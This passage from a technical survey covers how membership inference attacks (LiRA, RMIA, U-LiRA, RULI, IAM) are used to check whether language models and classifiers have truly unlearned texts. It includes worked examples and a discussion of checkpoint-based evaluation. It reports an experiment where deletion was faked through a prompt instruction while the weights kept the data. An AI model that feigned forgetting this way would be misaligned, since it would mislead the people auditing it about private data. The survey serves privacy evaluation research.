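The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) gets by with fewer reference models by comparing the text with other texts. It first calculates how much more probable the tested model makes the text than the reference models do:

R(z) = p(z; θ) / (average of p(z; θ′) over the reference models θ′)

For a language model, p can be the inverse of the perplexity, exp(−L). The score is the share of texts y in a sample from the general population for which R(z) is at least γ times R(y):

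RMIA score = P(R(z) / R(y) ≥ γ)

The constant γ sets how large the difference must be. The attack therefore needs a sample of comparable texts as well as reference models.

With a reference loss of 2.7, the election article at a loss of 2.3 has R = exp(0.4) = 1.49. If R lies between 0.9 and 1.1 for all the population texts and γ is 1, the RMIA score is 1. If unlearning then damages the model and halves the probability of every text, R falls to 0.75 for the article and to between 0.45 and 0.55 for the others, so the score is still 1. A drift that changes the probability of all texts by the same factor cancels out, which helps when an evaluator follows one text across checkpoints. But because the score cannot exceed 1, the fully fitted article, with a loss of 2.0 and R = 2.01, would also score 1, and the score would not show the partial forgetting.

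RMIA can work with only one or two reference models, but it is not always stronger than LiRA. Hayes and colleagues tried both attacks in their study of pretraining and chose LiRA because it was more effective on their language models.

### U-LiRA

LiRA compares "trained on the text" with "never trained on the text". After unlearning, neither description fits a forget-set text. In the LiRA example, the checkpoint's loss of 2.3 was implausible under both Gaussians, yet the ratio still favoured membership by 33 to 1. In their 2024 paper on unlearning, Hayes and colleagues therefore adapted the attack. Their version, U-LiRA, works as follows for a text z:

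1. Sample a training set that includes z and train a shadow model on it.
2. Run the unlearning algorithm on that model to remove z, and record the score of z.
3. Train another model on the same data without z, and record the score of z.
4. Repeat these steps many times, then fit one Gaussian to the scores from the unlearned models and another to the scores from the models that never saw z.
5. Score z under the model being tested and compute the probability that z was unlearned:

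P(unlearned) = N(s; μ_u, σ²_u) / [N(s; μ_u, σ²_u) + N(s; μ_r, σ²_r)]

The subscript u stands for the unlearned shadow models and r for the retrained ones. A value above ½ means the attack classifies z as unlearned. Perfect unlearning would give ½ for every text.

For the election article, suppose the unlearned shadow models have an average loss of 2.3 and the retrained ones 2.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A tested loss of 2.3 then gives a probability of 0.9997. If further unlearning raises both the unlearned average and the tested loss to 2.65, the probability falls to 0.53. If both overshoot to 3.5, the probability returns to almost 1. U-LiRA thus detects both under-unlearning and over-unlearning without the evaluator having to decide in advance whether the loss will be too low or too high.

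For their image experiments, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 classifiers and ran unlearning on 40 forget sets for each, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They compared U-LiRA with an attack that uses less compute and fits one rule to all images. Without any unlearning, both were about 78% accurate. After the two best unlearning methods, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the single-rule attack's. The two attacks still ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the single-rule attack may be good enough to choose between methods even though it understates how much they leak.

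Researchers working with the PaLM 2 language model used ten unlearned models and ten models trained without the texts as shadow models, and attacked the remaining models. To follow an unlearning run, the evaluator saves each shadow run at the same points and fits a new Gaussian for each point. The retrained models stay the same, so a whole attack curve needs no more training runs than a single point.

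The Gaussian assumption can fail because unlearning may push a text's loss to one value in some runs and to a different value in others. In an artificial example of this kind, U-LiRA was about 58% accurate, while a version with a more flexible density estimate was nearly 80% accurate. For one real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%, so a result near chance may come from a poor fit.

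### RULI

U-LiRA also assumes that unlearning other texts leaves the loss of a never-trained text unchanged but, as the previous section explained, it can shift. RULI, the method with which Naderloui and colleagues ran the separate privacy and retraining tests described there, avoids this assumption with three groups of shadow models:

- models that trained on z and then unlearned it, together with other texts (distribution Q_u);
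- models that never trained on z but unlearned other texts (Q_h, for "held out");
- models that never trained on z and unlearned nothing (Q_r).

It estimates each distribution with a smoothed histogram instead of a Gaussian and computes two likelihood ratios:

privacy leakage = p(s | Q_u) / p(s | Q_h)

efficacy = p(s′ | Q_u) / p(s′ | Q_r)

The efficacy test is the retraining test from the previous section. Its score s′ comes from the unlearned model if z was in the forget set, and from a model without any unlearning if z was never in the training data. The score s, in contrast, always comes from the unlearned model.

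In their language-model experiment, Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70m and GPT-2 small on 15,000 records from Wikipedia articles, with 1,000 of the seven-token sequences as targets. They unlearned the targets with either NPO or gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retained data, then fine-tuned further on the retained data to repair the damage. The efficacy test distinguished unlearned sequences from never-trained ones with up to 90% accuracy on Pythia-70m. In the privacy test, Pythia-70m generally leaked more than GPT-2 small, especially after gradient ascent. For every combination of model and method, RULI also beat an attack that used one rule for all sequences. Both models are very small by current standards, and seven tokens is much shorter than a news article, so these results are weak evidence of how well unlearning would hide a whole document in a large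 model.

RULI reduces computation by giving each shadow model a mixture of targets in different roles. For 1,200 targets with 30 unlearned shadow models each, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that it takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. The choice of test affected the results less than the choice of targets. Against SCRUB on CIFAR-10, their implementation of U-LiRA was 53.8% accurate on random images of one class and 62.8% on especially vulnerable images. RULI reached 65.5% on the vulnerable images. Against the pruning method, U-LiRA was slightly more accurate than RULI on the same images, at 55.7% compared with 54.4%.

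### Interpolated Approximate Measurement

LiRA and RMIA test whether a text was in the training data. The Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM) of Wang and colleagues instead estimates the graded membership score s from the previous section. IAM requires the model from before unlearning and at least one shadow model that never saw the text.

#### The scoring rule

For a classifier with confidence p in the correct label, IAM first converts the confidence into a response:

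r = −log(−log p)

Confidence values close to 1 are hard to tell apart, and the double logarithm spreads them out. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 moves the response from 4.6 to 6.9. But the response grows without limit as p approaches 1, so tiny differences between very confident models can dominate the result. The bounded version prevents this with two small constants:

r = −log(ε₁ − log(p + ε₂))

With ε₁ = 0.01 and a negligible ε₂, the same rise in confidence raises the response only from 3.9 to 4.5, and no response can exceed about 4.6. Wang and colleagues show the effect on an easy image to which the tested model gives a confidence of 0.99. The unbounded version with 128 shadow models gave this image a membership score of 0.31, and the bounded version with a single shadow model gave 0.67, which they consider more reasonable.

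IAM then places m levels at equal distances between the shadow model's response and the original model's response:

rᵢ = ((m − i)/(m − 1)) · r(shadow) + ((i − 1)/(m − 1)) · r(original)

Level 1 represents pure generalisation and level m a complete fit. For each level except the last, IAM fits a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, and computes qᵢ, the probability that the tested model's response is higher than a response drawn from that level. The score is a weighted average:

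score = Σ i·qᵢ / Σ i, for i = 1 to m − 1

The weights increase with the level because a model that never saw the text still has about a 50% chance of exceeding a typical response at level 1. With m = 2 and a Gaussian instead of the Gumbel distribution, the score is the same as offline LiRA's.

#### The double flip for language models

Language models are rarely close to certain about a whole text. Wang and colleagues measure confidence as the inverse of the perplexity, so even typical training text reaches only 0.03 to 0.1. The difficult cases are therefore at the low end of the scale, not the high end. IAM replaces the confidence p with 1 − p before the transform so that the double logarithm spreads out the low values. This reverses the direction of the score, so IAM subtracts the result from 1 at the end.

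When p is small, −log(1 − p) is close to p, and the unbounded response is close to −log p, which is the loss. On language models, IAM therefore roughly places a text's loss on a line between the shadow model's loss and the original model's loss.

#### A worked case

The election article is again the example. Its loss is 2.7 under the shadow model, 2.0 under the original model and 2.3 under the unlearned model, which gives confidences exp(−L) of 0.067, 0.135 and 0.100. With ε₁ = 0.01, the flipped and bounded responses are 2.53, 1.86 and 2.16. The example uses m = 5 and assumes a standard deviation of 0.2 at every level.

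| Level | Average response | Probability that 2.16 is higher | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.49 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.78 | 4 |

The weighted average is (0.00 + 0.24 + 1.47 + 3.12)/10 = 0.48, and the second flip gives a membership score of 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. For comparison, the unlearned model keeps 0.4 of the original 0.7 reduction in loss, or 57%. The same weighted average and flip give a score of 0.92 for the original model and 0.11 for a model with the shadow model's loss, so neither reaches an end of the scale.

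These values depend heavily on the assumed spread. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the original model scores 0.68 and the shadow-like model 0.25. This matters because a single shadow model cannot show how much responses to a text vary between models, so IAM instead uses the variation in one model's responses across different texts. Wang and colleagues justify this by proving that both variances have the same upper limit, but the two variances could still be very different.

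#### Results on LLaMA-2 7B

For the BBC articles, Wang and colleagues used CroissantLLM, an existing English and French model with 1.3 billion parameters, as the shadow model instead of training one. On the exactly retrained model, IAM gave retained texts an average score of 0.84 and removed texts 0.33, so even complete deletion did not bring the score to 0. One likely reason is that CroissantLLM never trained on the retained BBC articles, so a retrained model that has learned the house style from them appears partly fitted to the removed texts by comparison. An evaluator should therefore compare an unlearned model's scores with about 0.33 in this case, but would need a retrained model to find that baseline.

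Wang and colleagues also tested two ways of faking deletion by adding text to the prompt. One was an instruction to respond as if the model did not know the BBC data. Neither method changes the weights, so the model has forgotten nothing. IAM gave the supposedly removed texts average scores of 0.90 and 0.91, correctly indicating that they are still there. Wang and colleagues also used saved fine-tuning checkpoints to test whether the scores follow partial forgetting.

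### Cost and accuracy compared

The table below gives Wang and colleagues' AUCs for separating retained from removed BBC texts when the attacks are run on the exactly retrained LLaMA-2 7B. For LiRA and RMIA, they used the original model and one shadow model, although LiRA normally uses far more shadow models.

| Score | Extra models to train | Other requirements | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | None | None | 0.875 |
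| Loss / zlib size | None | Texts of similar length | 0.893 |
| Min-K% | None | Probability of each token | 0.878 |
| Min-K%++ | None | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | 0.847 |
| Ratio to a reference | None if a suitable model exists | Reference that did not train on the text | 0.913 |
| Neighbours with early checkpoint | None | Saved checkpoints and similar examples | Not tested |
| RMIA | 1 or 2 | Sample of comparable texts | 0.928 |
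| LiRA | 128 to 256 for the usual version | Knowledge of the training procedure | 0.930 |
| IAM | 1, or none if a suitable model exists | Original model | 0.936 |
| RULI | 60 in the language-model tests | Unlearning runs on the shadow models | Not tested |
| U-LiRA | 20 in the PaLM 2 test, 256 for images | Unlearning runs on the shadow models | Not tested |

Most of the improvement here requires no extra training. Replacing the loss with a ratio raises the AUC by 0.038, and replacing the ratio with IAM adds another 0.023. IAM's AUC is only 0.006 higher than LiRA's, and the two figures have standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.004. The gap was wider on the CIFAR-100 image data, where Wang and colleagues again allowed one shadow model: IAM scored 0.909 and LiRA 0.879.

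## Fine-tuning checkpoints as stand-ins for partly unlearned models

The AUCs in the table above come from exactly retrained models, so an evaluator knows the right answer for each text. Approximate unlearning may leave a text only partly forgotten, and Wang and colleagues point out that even the people who own the model and run the unlearning algorithm do not know how completely it has unlearned a given text. If a text scores 0.4 after gradient ascent, the evaluator has no correct value to compare that score with.

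Their solution is to treat partly trained models as partly unlearned ones. They take a model that has never trained on the texts, train it until it has learned them, and save checkpoints along the way. In reverse order, the checkpoints resemble a model that gradually forgets, so they can test a score against the degree of forgetting implied by each checkpoint's position in the run.

### The image series

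Wang and colleagues worked out the method on classifiers. For each image dataset, they set aside 20,000 training images for the shadow models and used the rest for the original model. The shadow models therefore learned to classify images of the same kind without training on the original model's images. The series starts from these models:

1. Take 10 shadow models.
2. Train each one further on the original model's training images until it matches the original's training and test accuracy. This typically took more than 100 epochs.
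3. Save 20 checkpoints at equal intervals from each run, for a total of 200.
4. Label every training image at the i-th checkpoint with a membership score of i/20, so the labels rise from 0.05 to 1.
5. Run each attack on the checkpoints and compute the Spearman correlation between its scores and the labels.

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the scores always rise with the labels, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the scores always fall as the labels rise. The table gives the main results. Some attacks have a version that also uses the original model as an example of a fully fitted one. UnLeak is a classifier trained on the differences between a model's outputs before and after unlearning.

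| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.053 | 0.440 | 0.141 | 0.015 |
| LiRA, without original model | −0.177 | 0.341 | −0.021 | 0.060 |
| LiRA, with original model | 0.247 | 0.637 | 0.452 | 0.194 |
| RMIA, without original model | −0.339 | 0.408 | −0.020 | 0.087 |
| RMIA, with original model | −0.359 | 0.405 | −0.075 | 0.207 |
| UnLeak | 0.430 | 0.672 | 0.559 | 0.226 |
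| IAM, without original model | 0.480 | 0.713 | 0.649 | 0.181 |
| IAM, with original model | 0.480 | 0.713 | 0.647 | 0.259 |

IAM has the highest correlation on every dataset. This is partly expected, because IAM and the series rest on the same assumption. IAM places a model's response on a line from a shadow model to the original model, and the series consists of shadow models that come progressively closer to matching the original.

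RMIA's results are the most surprising. When Wang and colleagues removed 500 random CIFAR-10 images by exact retraining, RMIA separated them from the retained images with an AUC of 0.64, better than any other attack except IAM. Yet its correlation on the CIFAR-10 series is clearly negative. (The paper's text places the negative correlations on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, but its table has them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.) Wang and colleagues note that the scores have a long tail of unusually high values and conclude that RMIA works mainly on fully fitted examples. That can explain a weak correlation but not a negative one, because a rank correlation ignores how extreme the outliers are. On average, RMIA's scores must have fallen as the models learned the images.

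A low positive correlation is harder to interpret. All images at a checkpoint have the same label, so the correlation has to combine several checkpoints, and differences between images then lower it. Suppose an easy image scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at four successive checkpoints, while a hard one scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation with the labels is 1 for each image alone but 0.49 for all eight scores together, because the easy image scores higher at the first checkpoint than the hard one at the last.

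### The language-model series

For LLaMA-2 7B, the five-epoch run on BBC articles supplied both the original model and the series of checkpoints. The pretrained model had not seen the articles, so it could serve as the starting point. Wang and colleagues used a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a chunk size of 256. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps but do not report the batch size, which determines the total number of checkpoints. With 32 sequences per batch, five epochs on the 7,753 training sequences would take about 1,200 steps and give 24 checkpoints. They state the i/20 labeling rule only for the image series, but the language-model labels presumably also follow each checkpoint's position in the run.

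CroissantLLM, the shadow model, differs from LLaMA-2 in both architecture and training data. In the image tests, a mismatch in training data lowered IAM's scores only slightly. When the shadow models were trained on CINIC-10 instead of CIFAR-10, IAM's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.67 to 0.65 and its correlation from 0.48 to 0.47.

The next table lists the correlations alongside the AUCs on exactly retrained models, most of which are repeated from the previous section. Only the correlations come from the checkpoints. The last column is a rough calculation, explained below the table.

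| Score | AUC on retrained models | Correlation on checkpoints | Correlation expected from the AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.541 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.875 | 0.385 | 0.42 |
| Loss / zlib size | 0.893 | 0.407 | 0.45 |
| Ratio to a reference | 0.913 | 0.458 | 0.48 |
| SURP | 0.872 | 0.336 | 0.42 |
| Min-K% | 0.878 | 0.167 | 0.43 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.847 | 0.336 | 0.39 |
| LiRA | 0.930 | 0.425 | 0.52 |
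| RMIA | 0.928 | 0.508 | 0.51 |
| IAM | 0.936 | 0.509 | 0.53 |

SURP uses tokens that are improbable even though the model was confident in its prediction. The bag-of-words classifier uses only a text's vocabulary, not the model. Its AUC is close to 0.5, which indicates that the random split left little difference between the two groups of texts.

The highest correlation is only 0.51, which looks poor next to an AUC of 0.94. But differences between texts limit the correlation even for a score that follows every text perfectly. Suppose each text's score rises in a straight line along the series by the same amount d, measured in standard deviations of the scores at a single checkpoint, and that the scores at each checkpoint have a Gaussian distribution. If training on a text accounts for the whole rise, then:

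AUC = Φ(d/√2)

correlation ≈ d/√(12 + d²)

The 12 appears because labels spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. An AUC of 0.93 implies a d of about 2.1 and therefore a correlation of about 0.52. RMIA and IAM come close to the correlations the formula predicts, so their moderate correlations do not mean that they track partial learning badly. The formula is only a rough guide. On the CIFAR-10 series, it predicts a correlation of 0.18 for IAM, but the actual correlation was 0.48. Image classifiers may not fit the formula's assumptions, or the scores may have risen partly for reasons unrelated to the particular images.

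Min-K% is the clearest exception. It separates retained from removed texts slightly better than the loss does, but its correlation is less than half as high and far below the expected 0.43. A score can therefore identify which texts a model trained on without being a good measure of how far the model has learned them. Wang and colleagues do not explain the result. Min-K% uses only the few hardest tokens in a text, and these may stay improbable for most of the run and become probable only near the end. The score would then be informative for a fully fitted text but would hardly change before that. LiRA has the same problem to a lesser degree. It has the second-highest AUC, but a simple ratio of losses has a higher correlation.

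The series seems to be slightly less simple than described, because the bag-of-words correlation is not zero. A bag-of-words classifier doesn't use the model, so it gives a text the same score at every checkpoint. If all texts also have the same labels at each checkpoint, the correlation must be zero, apart from sampling error. Wang and colleagues report 0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.004. The labels may have differed between texts, or the classifier may have been refitted for different checkpoints. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking of most scores.

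### Hidden texts and removed texts

The faked-deletion test from the previous section, in which a prompt hid the texts but the weights stayed the same, is another case with a known answer. Besides the written instruction, Wang and colleagues tried prefixing each sequence with a corrupted copy of itself, with half the characters replaced at random.

IAM's scores stayed at about 0.9 for the hidden texts, compared with 0.33 for the removed ones, but LiRA and RMIA give less clear results. After Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, LiRA gave the removed texts 0.18 and the hidden ones only 0.07 to 0.08, which wrongly suggests that the prompt deleted texts more thoroughly than retraining did. But the retained texts scored just as low under the unchanged model, at 0.06 to 0.07, so an evaluator who compared the two groups within that model would correctly conclude that the prompt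 had not removed anything. The same is true of RMIA, which gave both groups about 0.25. Comparing rescaled scores across models is risky because they depend on the most extreme texts in each test.

The language-model series sets its zero point at the pretrained model, but successful deletion should produce the retrained model, which has learned from the retained articles. The same problem probably kept IAM's score for removed texts at 0.33. In the invented election example, the retrained model's loss is 36% of the way from the pretrained model's to the fine-tuned model's. An evaluator who reads such a series backwards and requires a score of zero would be requiring the model to also forget what it legitimately learned from other articles.

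The image series has less of this problem because its starting models had already trained on 20,000 images of the same kind.

### One label for every text

The i/20 rule assumes that a model learns all its training examples at the same pace, but Wang and colleagues' data suggest that it doesn't. They recorded how confident 128 shadow models were in the correct class of 30,000 training images that these models had not trained on. The average confidence was at least 0.9 for 27.5% of the images and below 0.1 for 20.8%. Training can hardly change the response to an image in the first group, yet the image's i/20 label still rises from 0.05 to 1. A score that stays flat for such an image is arguably right, but it counts as an error in the correlation.

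Texts also differ in when a model begins to memorise them. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) separates learning a language from memorising particular strings, and gives each string its own threshold for when memorisation begins. A formulaic market report and an unusual personal essay would cross their thresholds at different checkpoints, so a single label cannot represent both.

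In the first epoch, the order of the data adds another difference. With 32 sequences per batch, the model has trained on 1,600 of the 7,753 sequences by the first checkpoint at step 50. It cannot yet have memorised the other 79%, but they have the same label as those 1,600. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured memorisation over a longer run, across the checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models trained largely in a single pass. They found that memorisation depended on data order and learning rate, and was stronger and more persistent in larger models. In a run of several epochs, a model may therefore partly lose a text between passes, even though the label keeps rising. The image checkpoints are at least five epochs apart, so they don't have the first-epoch problem.

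If an evaluator instead labeled each text by how far the model's loss on it had fallen, loss would be the standard by definition, and the test could not show whether another score measures forgetting better.

### Equal steps and unequal learning

The rule also raises the label by the same amount between any two neighbouring checkpoints, but learning is rarely that even. If a text's loss falls from 2.7 to 2.2 in the first quarter of a run and then slowly to 2.0, 71% of the total fall has happened by the time the label reaches 0.25.

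For a single text, this does not affect the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the checkpoints. It matters more when an evaluator combines many texts. If the scores level off early, the later checkpoints have different labels even though the model has learned almost the same amount at each, and small random changes then lower the correlation. It matters even more if someone reads the label as an amount and concludes that checkpoint 10 of 20 is half unlearned. The series supports claims about order (for example, that the model has learned more at checkpoint 15 than at checkpoint 10) better than claims about amount.

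Wang and colleagues support the assumption of steady progress with a textbook account of how training loss falls as a model overfits. That account describes the average over a dataset, and individual examples may not follow the same path. There is also evidence that the main kind of learning changes during training. Rita and colleagues found that their neighbour attack worked best with checkpoints from the early epochs and became steadily weaker with later ones, which fits the idea that generalisation comes before memorisation. If so, the early checkpoints mostly reflect general learning and the late ones mostly memorisation.

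### Training in reverse and real unlearning

The checkpoints also differ from real unlearned models because fine-tuning teaches the forget set and the retain set together. A checkpoint from the middle of the run has half learned both, whereas a partly unlearned model should have lost some of the forget set and kept the retain set. With a random split, the retain-against-forget AUC stays near 0.5 throughout the series, so the series cannot show whether a score would detect selective forgetting.

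Some real unlearning methods produce models unlike any checkpoint in the series. Wang and colleagues applied IAM to seven unlearning methods after removing a whole class of images or records. On CIFAR-100, an exactly retrained model had an average score of 0.81 on retained images and 0.01 on removed ones. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, came close with 0.83 and 0.01. Gradient ascent left the removed images at 0.59. On the Purchase data, the L-Codec method scored 0.35 on retained records and 0.54 on removed ones, so it damaged the records it should have kept more than those it should have erased. None of these pairs of scores resembles those of a checkpoint from ordinary training, where the two scores rise together.

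These results also depend on the task. Removing an entire class is relatively easy to detect. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, removed random images instead and reached a different conclusion about Fisher forgetting. They estimated the share of removed images that looked like non-members. With 5% of CIFAR-100 removed, that share was 90% after exact retraining, 76% after SCRUB and 33% after Fisher forgetting.

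The series also contains no over-unlearned models. Its least-trained model has never trained on the texts, but gradient ascent can push losses on them far above that model's. A score could therefore track the whole series correctly and still fail to detect over-unlearning. IAM has this weakness because its scale stops at pure generalisation.

A more basic objection is that the course of unlearning may depend on the order in which a model learned its data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers models trained in several stages and unlearning methods that use only gradients from the forget set. It concludes that such a method cannot match the retrained model without information about the order of the stages. Two models that learned the same texts in a different order may thus respond differently to the same gradient ascent. Checkpoints from one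 fine-tuning run show how one model learned the texts, and unlearning need not pass through the same states in reverse.

Sun and colleagues go further and argue that unlearned examples are fundamentally different from examples a model has never seen. In their account, training on an example pulls the model towards it and unlearning pushes the model away, while an unseen example does neither. A membership attack compares only trained and unseen examples, so its failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model has forgotten the unlearned ones. They support this with an upper bound on the attack's error that grows with the mismatch between the data used to build the attack and the unlearned examples, although a higher bound doesn't show that the actual error is larger.

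Sun and colleagues' experiments reuse the image benchmark that Wang and colleagues released, but with exactly retrained models instead of the checkpoint series. These models never trained on the removed images, so a perfect method would identify 100% of them as non-members. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the images removed, IAM identified 89% of them as non-members when the model was a ResNet-18, the architecture Wang and colleagues had used, but only 64% when it was the larger ResNet-50. For a vision transformer on CINIC-10 with 10% removed, IAM identified 41%. Sun and colleagues' method identified between 90% and 94% in these three cases. This is good evidence that IAM's accuracy depends on the architecture, but it does not test Sun and colleagues' claim about unlearned examples, because retraining does not push a model away from the removed images.

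In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model on the retain set only and test their measure at different points in training. At every checkpoint, the training data includes the retain set but not the forget set, so whether the model was trained on a set always has a yes-or-no answer and they don't need graded labels. Their measure assumes that examples used to train the same model have related outputs. They split a group of examples in half, measure the statistical dependence between the two halves' outputs, and check whether it is closer to the dependence found in known training data or in test data.

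For ResNet-18 models fully trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data excluded, the measure classified groups of 400 images with an F1 score of 0.87 and groups of 2,000 with 0.99 (1 is perfect). A test like this could work for a publisher with thousands of articles, but not for someone who wants a single text deleted. It also doesn't provide a way to check how well a score reflects partial forgetting, which was the purpose of the graded series.

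### News style and the holdout control

The most serious problem with the language-model series is that a score can rise along it without any memorisation. As the background section explained, learning the BBC's house style and the news of the period also lowers the model's loss on BBC articles it never trained on. This loss falls as the labels rise, so a score that measured only familiarity with BBC news would still correlate positively with the labels.

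Wang and colleagues had a holdout set but report correlations only for training texts. Using their released code and logs, *Unlearning_Inference_IAM* (2025), others could add a simple control by scoring the holdout articles at the same checkpoints and seeing how much of the rise also appears in them. In the invented example below, the losses are averages over each set.

| Step | Label | Forget-set loss | Holdout loss | Fall in forget-set loss | Fall in holdout loss | Difference |
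|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 600 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 900 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 2.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The i/20 rule overstates memorisation at step 300, even though the forget-set loss falls almost exactly in step with the label. By then, that loss has fallen by 0.30, but the loss on the holdout articles has also fallen by 0.25. Only the remaining 0.05 is specific to the forget set, which is 7% of the final value of 0.70. When the checkpoints are used in reverse order to represent unlearning, the label counts the step-300 checkpoint as 75% unlearned, although 93% of the memorisation has gone.

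Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Lesci and colleagues introduced it for measuring memorisation across checkpoints. With F for the forget set, H for the holdout set, θ₀ for the pretrained model and θ_c for a later checkpoint, it is:

memorisation at c = [L(θ₀; F) − L(θ_c; F)] − [L(θ₀; H) − L(θ_c; H)]

The estimate is valid if, without training on the forget set, its average loss would have changed by the same amount as the holdout set's. Lesci and colleagues call this assumption parallel trends. It is weaker than assuming that the two sets are equally difficult. In the example, the holdout articles are harder by 0.10 from the start, and a direct comparison of the two losses would count that 0.10 as memorisation before any training had taken place. The method subtracts it. It cannot remove a difference in trends, however. If the forget set contained more sports reports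 and the model learned sports reporting especially quickly, the estimate would be too high. (Lesci and colleagues use "residual memorisation" for what remains at the end of training, not for what remains after unlearning.)

Difference-in-differences gives an average for a group, so it cannot supply a better label for each text. An earlier, 2024 version of Wang and colleagues' paper included a related control for single examples. It measured how much confidence in an example changed between the original and the unlearned model, and compared this with the changes for examples that neither model had trained on. A change that was ordinary for unseen examples did not count as unlearning. IAM has no such control, and its shadow model stays the same along the series. An article's IAM score therefore rises when the article becomes easier to predict because the model has learned BBC style, just as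 it does when the model has memorised the article.

As a control for any attack score, the evaluator can compute the forget-against-holdout AUC at every checkpoint, including the pretrained model. If the model is learning only style, the scores of both sets rise together and the AUC stays near its starting value. If it is memorising the forget set, that set's scores rise more than the holdout scores and the AUC rises. Read from the last checkpoint back to the pretrained model, the AUC curve gives a fairer picture of what forgetting should look like than the raw scores do.

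Holdout loss can be a misleading baseline in long runs, because overfitting can make it rise again. Suppose that after step 1,200 the holdout loss rises from 2.80 to 2.95 while the forget-set loss stays at 2.00. The difference in the table would grow from 0.70 to 0.85, although the model fits the forget set no better than before. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* therefore compares a string's training loss with the lowest loss the string reaches in any epoch of a run that excludes it. Under this stricter standard, memorisation never begins earlier than under a comparison at the same epoch, and the estimate is never higher. Running this test for every text takes a lot of compute, but an evaluator can apply the same idea by using the holdout set's lowest average loss so far, which keeps the estimate in the example at 0.70.

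## Attack success during an unlearning run

Fine-tuning checkpoints show how a model learns texts, so an evaluator who uses them to study forgetting has to assume that forgetting reverses the course of learning. Checkpoints saved during the unlearning run make that assumption unnecessary. They can also show whether an attack's success falls and then rises again within a single run, which a comparison of the models before and after unlearning would miss.

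### Ten epochs of unlearning on PaLM 2

An early example is the 2024 experiment on PaLM 2 by Hayes and colleagues. They fine-tuned the model for 15 epochs on LIMA, a collection of 1,000 prompts and high-quality responses from online forums, together with 300 examples of their own:

- 100 random strings of letters and digits;
- 100 private facts, such as a named person's salary;
- 100 false answers, such as one saying that the moon is made of cheddar cheese and cardboard.

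After fine-tuning, the model completed each of the 300 prompts with the planted response. Hayes and colleagues then unlearned one group at a time for 10 epochs, either by gradient ascent on that group or by further training on retained examples only. After each epoch they ran U-LiRA and a weaker attack that uses one rule for all texts. Each U-LiRA result combines 2,000 guesses, one for each of 100 texts under each of 20 models.

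U-LiRA's accuracy on the private facts and false answers fell slowly and was still about 80% after 10 epochs. When the model trained only on retained examples, the random strings were hardest to detect after epoch 2, became easier to detect from epoch 3, and by epoch 10 were as detectable as before unlearning. The weaker attack was much less accurate than U-LiRA, so an evaluator who relied on it could have concluded that unlearning had worked.

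The 80% figure may slightly overstate the failure. The models that had never trained on the texts were fine-tuned on LIMA alone, whereas exact retraining would have kept the other 200 planted examples. An unlearned model could therefore differ from these models even after completely forgetting the target group. This effect is probably small compared with that of memorising the facts, but Hayes and colleagues do not measure it.

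### The dip and rebound

U-LiRA detects a difference between unlearned and never-trained models in either direction. Suppose a text's loss has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ under both kinds of model, and the two averages are μ_u and μ_r. The best possible accuracy is then:

accuracy = Φ(|μ_u − μ_r| / 2σ)

Because of the absolute value, accuracy falls to 50% as the unlearned average approaches the never-trained average, then rises again once the unlearned average has passed it. In the plots by Hayes and colleagues, the two loss distributions for the random strings overlap at epoch 2 and later separate again with their positions swapped. By then the strings have higher losses than they would under a model that never saw them, so the attack can identify them again.

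The overshoot from training on retained examples alone is harder to explain, because this method never directly raises the loss on the strings. One likely reason is that the unlearned models had up to 10 more epochs of training on mostly ordinary English than the comparison models, which would make random characters even less probable.

The losses on the private facts moved in the same direction but more slowly, and by epoch 10 they were only part of the way to the never-trained level. A longer run might have taken them past it as well. Attack success that is still falling at the last checkpoint may therefore rise again if unlearning continues.

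The forget-against-holdout AUC keeps falling through 0.5 towards 0 instead of rebounding, so the same run can produce a V-shaped U-LiRA curve and a steadily falling AUC curve.

Later work on language models also found overshooting. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) reports that the loss on the forget set kept rising during unlearning until it exceeded the retrained model's. *RippleBench* (2025) measured accuracy on biology questions at eight checkpoints for several unlearning methods. With one method, accuracy on questions close to the unlearned topic dropped sharply at first and later partly recovered, while with another it fell throughout. These curves show that forgetting can be uneven over a run, but because they measure question answering, they don't show how exposed the training texts were.

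### Texts that need different stopping points

Even if the evaluator knew the never-trained loss of every text, one stopping point might not suit them all. In this invented example, the model forgets half of the forget-set texts quickly and half slowly. The never-trained losses in each half, and in the holdout set, average 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

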